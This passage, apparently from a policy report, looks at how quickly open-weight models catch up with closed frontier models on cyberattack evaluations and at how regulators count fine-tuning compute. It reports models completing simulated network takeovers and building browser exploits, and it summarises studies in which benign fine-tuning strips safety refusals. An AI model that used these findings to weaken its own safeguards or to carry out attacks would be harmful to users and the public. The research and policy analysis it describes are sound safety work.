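| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
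| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Length of cyber task | Open-weight models | 5.7 months |

Mozilla's data also allow a rough estimate of how much ability a lag of a few months represents. If the task length that closed models can handle doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months means that they can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as open models can. Mozilla found a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means tasks 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long. When closed models could handle a 12-hour task, open models could handle one of about seven hours.

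### Why the figures differ

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of test. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, showed in *Prediction* (2026) that the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and that a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 measures from the same source, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two in coding, but had slipped back a little on most of the other tests.

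An index that weights coding heavily will show open models catching up even though in most respects they aren't. Dborin himself didn't believe the straight-line projection. On the date it gave for open models catching up, Raschka used another index from the same company and estimated that the leading open model was three months behind.

Researchers also differ over what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's scores are estimates with a margin of error, so it recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If an open model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's would lengthen the average lag from four months to six.

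The gap tends to be larger on longer tasks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, but on simulated attacks with many steps it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan.

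Evidence is mixed on whether cyber skills spread more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest they do, with a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills and four months for general ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber. A developer can also push one skill ahead of the rest, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or hold it back, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

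Most of these measurements probably understate the lag somewhat. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models, so they may have reached a given score months before the public record shows it. AISI's figures may slightly overstate the lag, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

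The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI found lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, compared with four to seven in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues, who chose separate benchmarks for each era, found that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each new era. But Epoch AI's average rose from three months in its October 2025 analysis to four in 2026. Mozilla's figures imply that open models are improving faster than closed ones, with the length of task they can handle doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this is the same kind of extrapolation that produced the 3 December date.

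These studies track the best open-weight model available at the time. Its developer is usually a large company or a well-funded lab, often in China, rather than a typical startup. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### How a fixed threshold ages

How soon a capability slips below a fixed threshold depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose that a capability takes *C* operations to train today, and that better methods cut the requirement by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it takes *C*/*g*^*t*. It falls below a threshold *T* when

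*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln *g*.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's higher threshold, after about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). This would take 3.3 years if the factor is 2, and 1.4 years if it is 5.

Epoch AI's database offers a rough check on *g*. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 6.4 times less. Training compute therefore fell by a factor of 2.8 a year between the two models. The true figure for this pair must be higher, because DeepSeek-V3 also scores better on the Capabilities Index, at 133 against 126. A value of 3 is therefore a reasonable illustration, though one pair of models can't establish a trend.

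More recent followers have saved far more compute than a steady trend of this kind would predict:

| Earlier model | Later model | Index scores | Time between | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 126, 133 | 21 months | 6.4 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 142, 142 | 3 months | 8 times |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | 147, 148 | 6.5 months | 86 times |

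At *g* = 3, the requirement would fall by less than half in six and a half months, so general progress can't explain the difference between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5. Moonshot may have used better data or more efficient methods, or learned from the outputs of other models, and xAI may have used more compute than it needed. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as speculative, but even if the true number were five times lower, Kimi K2.5 would have used about 17 times less compute than Grok 4.

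On these estimates, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 have about the same ability, but Grok 4 is above the American threshold, while Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, is below both that threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A rich laggard that copies efficiently may therefore remain exempt from the most extensive duties for longer than its spending power would suggest.

Legislators could update the thresholds, but there are good reasons both to raise and to lower them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months while the EU's threshold has not changed, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26. This would keep the law focused on the leading developers, but it would also exempt followers that match last year's leaders with a tenth of the compute.

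Lowering the threshold would keep those followers covered, but it would also bring in small research models. An American threshold that started at 10^26 and fell threefold a year would reach 10^23 after about 6.3 years, low enough to cover models as small as the Allen Institute's OLMo 7B. The EU can change its threshold without a new law, but Ansari points out that the Act contains no formula for doing so.

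### From Claude Mythos Preview to open weights

The ability to attack a computer network is the easiest capability to track over time, because AISI has given closed and open models the same test. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so success shows only that a model can attack a small, weakly protected system.

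Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the test, doing so in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16.

GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, averaged 11 steps. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 finished the test in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It was apparently the first open-weight model to finish. The lag was 111 days, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the date promised for K3's weights.

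With one success in ten, Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, a model more than five months older, while the best closed models by then averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best closed models achieved this on about 20 tasks and Kimi K3 on none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 on long attacks but had no verified success on the hardest set.

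Z.ai narrowed the gap in August. According to noze, it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed publishing the weights until 25 August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though it came behind both on ExploitBench. Such scores need some caution because models on one exploit benchmark often reached the goal through a flaw other than the intended one, according to the benchmark's own paper, cited by noze. For one model, the intended flaw accounted for only 36.4% of successes.

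The Firefox browser provides a more practical comparison. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The experiments differ too much to compare their success rates, but they show that both models could do this kind of work. GLM-5.3's weights were released within 140 days of the announcement of Mythos Preview.

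Barry's broader index gives a longer lag of six to seven months. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights, that is late January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So the lag depends on how much of the capability one requires. It took under four months for an open-weight model to succeed in a single attack on a weak network, but by October none had clearly matched Mythos Preview across the whole range of cyber skills.

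Frontier models had improved again by December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a much better protected network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If the lag remains at four to seven months, open-weight models will have this ability by about the middle of 2027.

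### Follow the capability, or use the warning

Some people conclude from the short lag that oversight has to extend to the developers who later acquire a capability. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals who run an open model on their own machines can manage teams of hacking agents without guardrails or monitoring.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI that support the same conclusion. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received. On this view, a law that covers only the leading developers requires scrutiny of each danger only while it is still fairly well contained.

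Others see the lag as a reason to keep the duties on frontier labs. AISI calls it a "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. This argument holds only if the danger appears at the frontier first, the lab tells someone, and defenders can do something useful in the months that remain. A disclosure rule addresses the second condition by requiring the lab to report the danger. It can work even if no law ever covers the laggards, because the aim is to make the world less vulnerable before they develop the same capabilities.

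The best evidence for this argument comes from Firefox. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. An attacker with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can no longer use those flaws against an up-to-date browser.

But Mozilla had the model itself. From a published risk report, it would have learned only that AI could now find such flaws, not where they were. Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 also shows that writing a fix isn't enough if attackers can study it before users install it. And although four months is plenty of time to update a browser, it is a short time to update old hospital equipment or to prepare defences against a biological weapon, which may require new treatments or controls on the sale of synthetic DNA.

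The measured lags start when a closed model becomes public, so a lab that reports a dangerous ability while the model is still in-house gives defenders extra time. California's law helps only partly, because labs send their summaries of internal risks to the state and the public report comes at release.

Early warning also fails if a follower reaches a dangerous capability first. GLM-5.3's score on CyberGym suggests that a developer behind the frontier overall can catch up in one skill by training for it, although in this case the danger was already known. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep offensive cyber skills out of malicious hands. If so, preparation is necessary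 whatever the disclosure rules require.

There is a strong case for applying disclosure rules to any developer whose models reach frontier capabilities, but that covers fewer developers than critics of the frontier laws usually have in mind. The models that closed the gap in 2026 came from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and a few others, and a startup that wants the same abilities can download them. If the startup runs a model unchanged, the original developer could already have disclosed the dangers for all users, and a second report would add little about what the model can do. A separate duty on the startup makes more sense if it changes the model in ways that increase its capabilities or remove its safeguards.

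## What fine-tuning changes in a model and how the law counts it

A company can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data, often without noticing and with very little computing power. Raising the model's general ability usually takes far more computing power. Rules based on training compute are therefore more likely to catch large gains in ability than weakened safeguards, and most proposals for counting compute better would not change that.

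### What a modifier can change

*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, ranks the ways companies customise models from light to heavy. A company can write better instructions for the model, adjust a setting such as the randomness of its answers, or connect it to a store of company documents, all without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and distillation, the heaviest form on the list, produces a new, smaller model.

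It isn't always clear whether a change affects the model at all. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and more than 80 policy documents and found no consistent line between a model and the system around it. Suppose a developer screens dangerous requests with a separate filter. A customer who runs the model without the filter has made it less safe, but has used no training compute and arguably hasn't modified the model.

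Fine-tuning is best at improving skill in one domain. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compares three families of fine-tuned models with the originals, including Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. Fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original training compute in every case, yet it could improve performance considerably, especially on narrow tasks. More recently, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 improved through post-training alone.

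General ability is harder to raise through fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos say that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. At that scale, it mostly brings out abilities the model already has. They acknowledge exceptions, including a method that greatly improved a model's performance on a range of tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

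Safeguards are the easiest of the three to change. Models learn to refuse harmful requests largely through their developers' fine-tuning, so further fine-tuning can remove those refusals. Some modifiers do this deliberately, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines public derivatives, including some without their original refusals. Modifiers who mean no harm can also weaken refusals.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

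Qi and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work and three later papers for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety training. It adds that a developer can filter out openly harmful training data, but harmless examples will pass through the filter.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) followed Qi and colleagues' set-up with Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The researchers trained each model for one pass through Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, then gave it harmful requests with no trick to get around its refusals. On a scale from 0 for no harmful help to 1 for full help, the scores for the answers rose substantially, to 0.30 for the Llama model and to 0.20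 and 0.22 for the Qwen models.

The researchers also tested copies of the models after pruning weights involved in producing harmful answers. After the same fine-tuning, the pruned copies scored 32% to 88% lower than the unpruned ones. An upstream developer may therefore be able to make safeguards more durable, although the protection was weakest in the largest model.

Several other experiments concern medical models, a good example of well-meant modification. In *SafeTune* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model took on a helpful clinical manner, but it also began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. It didn't learn more medicine, as its score on a medical exam slipped from 52.5% to 50.6%.

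*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in Japanese medical conversations and compared two sizes of Qwen3 with medical versions of each. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety-related measure. One test checked whether the model's judgment changed between paired cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details.

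| Experiment | Original model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeTune* | Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| *SafeTune* | Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) | 96.0% | 81.5% |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-8B | Safety score | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-32B | Safety score | 6.40 | 4.85 |
| *Stress-testing medical large language models* | Qwen3-8B | Pairs with a biased judgment | 6 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

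The last result is the weakest. By the researchers' Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The loss of refusals in *SafeTune* is much larger. The results from *JMedEthicBench* suggest that a bigger model is not necessarily better protected.

*DataShield* (2026) offers an explanation based on models' internal activity as they processed harmful requests, before and after harmless fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but had become more inclined to comply. This makes sense if nearly every example in the new training data rewards the model for doing what the user asks.

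The effect also appears in agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on apparently harmless agent tasks made models from several families more likely to carry out harmful ones. Adding a suitable opening to the models' responses made them refuse many of the harmful tasks again.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with the models they were fine-tuned from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe, while UltraMedical had consistently become safer. The paper concludes that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety if developers design it to.

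Repair can also be quick. *SafeTune* moved the medical model's weights, layer by layer, back towards those of the original. This took less than five seconds and restored many of the refusals with almost no effect on medical accuracy.

A developer has to know about a problem before repairing it, and one test may not reveal it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Safety scores varied, often substantially, even when the researchers kept the same data and settings and changed only the random seed, which sets the order of training examples and other chance details. A startup could test one version, get a reassuring result and release another that behaves differently.

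Comparisons between finished products are less informative than the before-and-after experiments. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on a standard set of 1,200 prompts. Three large commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 4.3% of the prompts. For small open models without special training in reasoning, the range was 10.8% to 21.8%, and two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to about 55%. These models differ in size and maker as well as in fine-tuning, so the gap could have several causes.

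These experiments complicate the idea that laggards need oversight because they are lax. A startup can choose respectable data, train competently and still publish a model less safe than the one it downloaded. Its mistake is failing to test the result. However, the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, well behind the frontier, and measured refusals rather than catastrophic harm.

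Accidentally weakening a model also makes little difference to a determined criminal, who can already download one with weak refusals, such as GLM-5.2. The weakened model's ordinary users, such as patients who trust a clinic's chatbot, are most at risk.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act does not specify when. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

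To see how high that bar is, take the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose that a startup fine-tunes it on one billion tokens, which is a lot of text for a specialised product. Using the same formula, the modification takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is 0.0067% of the original compute. The number of parameters is the same in both runs, so the share is one billion tokens divided by 15 trillion. The startup would have to use more than five trillion tokens to pass the one-third mark, which would be close to training a new model.

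The change in risk does not affect this calculation. Fine-tuning a model on a billion tokens of cookery counts the same as fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of virology, or on a billion tokens that happen to erase its refusals. The *SafeTune* experiment would have fallen far below the threshold. Assuming 500 tokens per consultation and three passes through the set, it used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Even for a model that only just counts as general-purpose, the one-third rule starts at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 150,000 times as much.

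The Commission sensibly uses a fraction rather than a fixed amount so that people who modify large and small models are treated equally. Training on a given quantity of data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed amount would catch people who modify large models sooner.

Sometimes the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it. In that case the guidelines provide two fallback figures:

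- a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model carries systemic risk;
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if it does not.

A startup fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model can use five trillion tokens before it becomes a provider if it knows the original compute, but only about 79 billion if it can't work that out. Upstream developers that keep their compute secret may therefore lower the threshold for their customers, though one billion tokens is still far below it.

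An earlier draft, from April 2025, would have covered many more developers who modify models. It set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The startup would have reached that threshold by training on about eight billion tokens. The Commission's final version raised the threshold for this model more than 600-fold.

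In the draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. That was a defensible view of catastrophic danger in early 2025, when few open-weight models were near the frontier, but it is harder to defend after a year in which open-weight models became able to attack simulated networks. The final guidelines also state that few modifications may currently meet the test, which they describe as "primarily forward-looking".

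If the original model carries no systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider need only document the modification, summarise the new training data and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original carries systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of risk assessment and incident reporting.

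The Commission justifies these heavier duties partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. Yet the fine-tuning experiments show that small modifications can also have unforeseen effects on safety. Under the guidelines, the compute figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. The AI Office could therefore, in principle, treat a startup as a provider if a small but dangerous modification changed the model's systemic risk.

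The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes that look unlikely. It states that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances, specifically" when they exceed one third, and presents the high threshold as a way to spare the vast majority of developers. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, also notes that nobody may be clearly responsible for documenting a modification below the threshold. The guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible, but the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell that provider about the change. A company that licenses a closed model can demand this information in a contract. This is harder for a company that publishes a model under an open licence, because too many conditions could disqualify the model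 from the open-source exemption. The guidelines don't specify whether several small modifications count together toward the threshold.

According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the one-third test applies only to downstream companies, and later training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle. Z.ai would therefore still be the provider when it turned GLM-5.2's base model into GLM-5.3. If another company had made the same improvement from the public weights with less than a third of the original compute, it would probably have had no provider duties.

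In further guidance issued in 2026, the AI Office explained that responsibility may shift with the extent of a modification and with who has operational control over the result, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Applying this guidance takes more judgment than applying a fixed fraction. Separately, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose modification makes an AI system "high-risk" under the Act may become the provider of that system, but this depends on what the system is for.

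### Whose compute counts in California

California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward a model's training compute and has no one-third rule. Both the Carnegie Endowment (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describe the total as cumulative. The law is harder to apply when one company did the original training and another did the fine-tuning.

Curl (2025), a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, asks in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* whether the second company has to include the first company's compute. He thinks the statute's text suggests that it does, but he shows that either answer causes problems.

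If the original compute counts, the law could cover companies that have little to do with advanced AI. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. If it fine-tuned a sufficiently large Qwen model to answer customers' questions, it could technically become a frontier developer. Because its revenue is above $500 million, it would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so Airbnb might not know whether the law applied, and California's regulators wouldn't know either.

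If the compute used to train the original model doesn't count, companies with a much closer interest in AI could avoid the law. Curl's examples are Cursor, which makes a programming tool, Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots. Each could fine-tune a powerful open-weight model and offer near-frontier capabilities to the public with no duties under SB 53. Whether the original compute counts will also be a question in New York.

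Cumulative counting currently makes no difference for the open-weight models with known compute estimates. A company that fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 would have to add 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 times the compute used to train the original, to bring the total to the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Cumulative counting will start to matter when someone publishes the weights of a model above that threshold.

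Anyone who then fine-tuned the model, even on a hundred examples, could become a frontier developer under the cumulative reading. A student or small startup would have only the lighter duties, but even that would be a strange result for a law whose findings include concern for smaller companies' freedom to innovate. California could also hardly monitor thousands of people who each made a slightly different copy.

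The cumulative reading could also affect companies that fine-tune a closed frontier model through the original developer's online service. That developer keeps the weights and can monitor how customers use the model, so a second set of duties would add little. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may help determine who has modified a model in such cases. California could adopt a similar test.

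As a compromise, Curl proposes that the state count cumulative compute but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. That would include Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. He accepts that this has its own ambiguities. It is unclear whether a bank with 500 machine-learning engineers would count, and Cursor could argue that it sells a programming tool rather than AI models.

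Curl looks to California's Department of Technology to make the change, but the department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The Attorney General could clarify the question sooner by explaining how the office interprets the current text, or a court could settle it in an enforcement case.

### SB 1047 and proposals for better counting

The vetoed SB 1047 dealt with this problem more explicitly. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that it would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new "covered model" if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. This would have applied only if the original was a covered model, above the bill's main threshold. Versions with less fine-tuning, and even unmodified copies, would have been in a separate category, "covered model derivatives".

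For a model just above the 10^26 FLOP threshold, the bill's figure of 3 × 10^25 was about 30% of the original training compute, close to the EU's one third. The figure was fixed, so the test would have been stricter for larger models. But it would not have covered a company that took a model slightly below 10^26 FLOP and trained it past the threshold. Under SB 53, it would at least be an open question whether to add the company's compute to the original amount.

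Pistillo and Villalobos take a more systematic approach to identifying when fine-tuning becomes "disguised model retraining". They suggest that fine-tuning compute should count towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They wrote about the EU Act and Executive Order 14110, which had the same 10^26 threshold and which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but their ideas would fit the state laws too.

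The figure comes from a well-known study of training, often called the Chinchilla paper. It found a regular relationship between compute and "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In the form that Pistillo and Villalobos use, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Random variation in loss is about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2%, which is large enough to be statistically convincing. The increase in compute that this requires is

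0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The formula identifies the smallest improvement a researcher could reliably detect, which isn't necessarily the smallest that could be dangerous. It also describes general training on broad data, while someone modifying a model usually concentrates on one skill. The formula is a reasonable way to spot someone continuing the original training under another name, but it doesn't measure risk.

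The table applies these tests to a modifier of the 70-billion-parameter model. The startup in the example used one billion tokens.

| Test | Fine-tuning compute needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| EU draft, April 2025 | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 7.9 billion |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 79 billion |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, point at which fine-tuning starts to count | 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.25 trillion |
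| EU guidelines, original compute known | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 trillion |
| SB 53, original compute included | 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 223 trillion |
| SB 1047 | Does not apply, since the original is below 10^26 FLOP | – |

The startup would have had to use almost eight times as much data to fall under even the strictest of these tests. Pistillo and Villalobos intend their rule to spare small modifiers. They estimate that 15% of a training run at 10^26 FLOP would cost over $15 million, and argue that only large organisations could pay for it. They also doubt that regulators could track ordinary fine-tuning, since by the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

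Pistillo and Villalobos's proposals on distillation would make more difference. The existing thresholds don't count the compute used to train the stronger "teacher" model. Curl suggests that California may need to include it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that the law either cover every model distilled from a teacher above the threshold or apply a threshold ten times lower to distilled models, which would be 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

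Covering every such student would close one loophole, in which a developer trains a huge teacher, keeps it in-house and sells only a distilled version that falls below the threshold. But the rule would also apply to some very small projects, such as Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that a team of six distilled from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is above the EU's higher threshold, so Orca's developer would have had the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

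The lower threshold is more acceptable, although the evidence for a factor of ten is thin. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Orca used about a tenth as much compute as ChatGPT, and MiniMA a fiftieth as much as its teacher model. In another experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of only 2.5. Some of their other examples compare model sizes rather than training compute. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such reductions.

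A tenfold reduction would still miss some important followers in America. Moonshot may have distilled Kimi K2.5 from a stronger model. If it did, the model's 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the reduced European threshold of 10^24 but not the reduced American one of 10^25. Officials would also have to establish that a model was distilled, but a developer can buy a rival's answers through an ordinary account and has little reason to admit it.

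Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest counting the compute that a model uses for each request, known as inference compute. By their estimate, raising it 100 to 1,000 times above the normal level gives roughly the same improvement as 100 times more training compute. For mathematics and coding, raising it 100,000 to 1,000,000 times is worth 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train normally uses about 10^11 per request. If a developer raised that to 10^14, the law would treat the model as though training had taken 10^26. (Their own example gives 10^15, but that is a 10,000-fold increase, not the 1,000-fold increase they describe.)

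This is the least practical of their proposals for open-weight models. Each user decides how long to run a downloaded model, so its developer can't know that when it publishes the weights. The exchange rate also varies between tasks, and Pistillo and Villalobos describe their example as purely illustrative. The proposal makes more sense for a company that runs its own model as a service and controls how much compute each request receives.

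### Risky changes that use little compute

Better counting of compute would help the rules cover developers that use someone else's work to approach the frontier. Including the teacher model's compute could cover a well-funded lab that distils a leading model, and counting compute cumulatively could cover a company that continues training another developer's model on a large scale. Some of these developers are laggards in the strict sense, and their models may be dangerous because they are capable.

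A compute threshold would do almost nothing about developers who weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. A threshold low enough to cover the *SafeTune* experiment would also cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model, including those whose models become safer. Compute measures the amount of training, but the effect on safeguards depends heavily on which behavior the training data reinforces.

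*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, explores the alternative of comparing the modified model's behaviour with the original's, using either scores on a range of abilities or answers to individual questions. Regulators could use compute or the amount of data as an easier substitute, but only after experiments had shown that it predicts changes in behaviour. The researchers know of no technique that can limit in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that one will appear soon.

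They don't propose a numerical threshold for behaviour, which they regard as a legal and political choice. Hacker and Holweg come closer to a workable rule by combining a compute threshold with a check for new or amplified risks. Under this rule, a modifier that used little compute could still take on duties if it made the model more dangerous. They also propose a public database of models and modifications, joint testing of original and modified models, and simpler ways for small companies to comply.

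Like a trigger based on capability, this trigger requires testing before anyone knows whether the duties apply, and safety scores can vary with the random seed. A narrower duty might avoid much of this difficulty. It could require companies that sell or publish a fine-tuned model to run the same safety tests a few times on both the original and the modified version, and to publish both sets of results. The UltraMedical team would have had favorable results to report, and the developer of a medical chatbot that had lost a third of its refusals would have learned of the problem before patients encountered it.

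## What smaller and later developers do and disclose about safety

The available surveys don't show that small developers take less care than frontier labs, and small developers do better on some measures of openness. The evidence is stronger against certain well-funded followers, many of them Chinese. They publish little about safety, and their models have often had weak safeguards in government tests. Some rich American developers have done no better.

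### Why a trailing developer might take risks

The usual argument is that a developer that is behind can catch up by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

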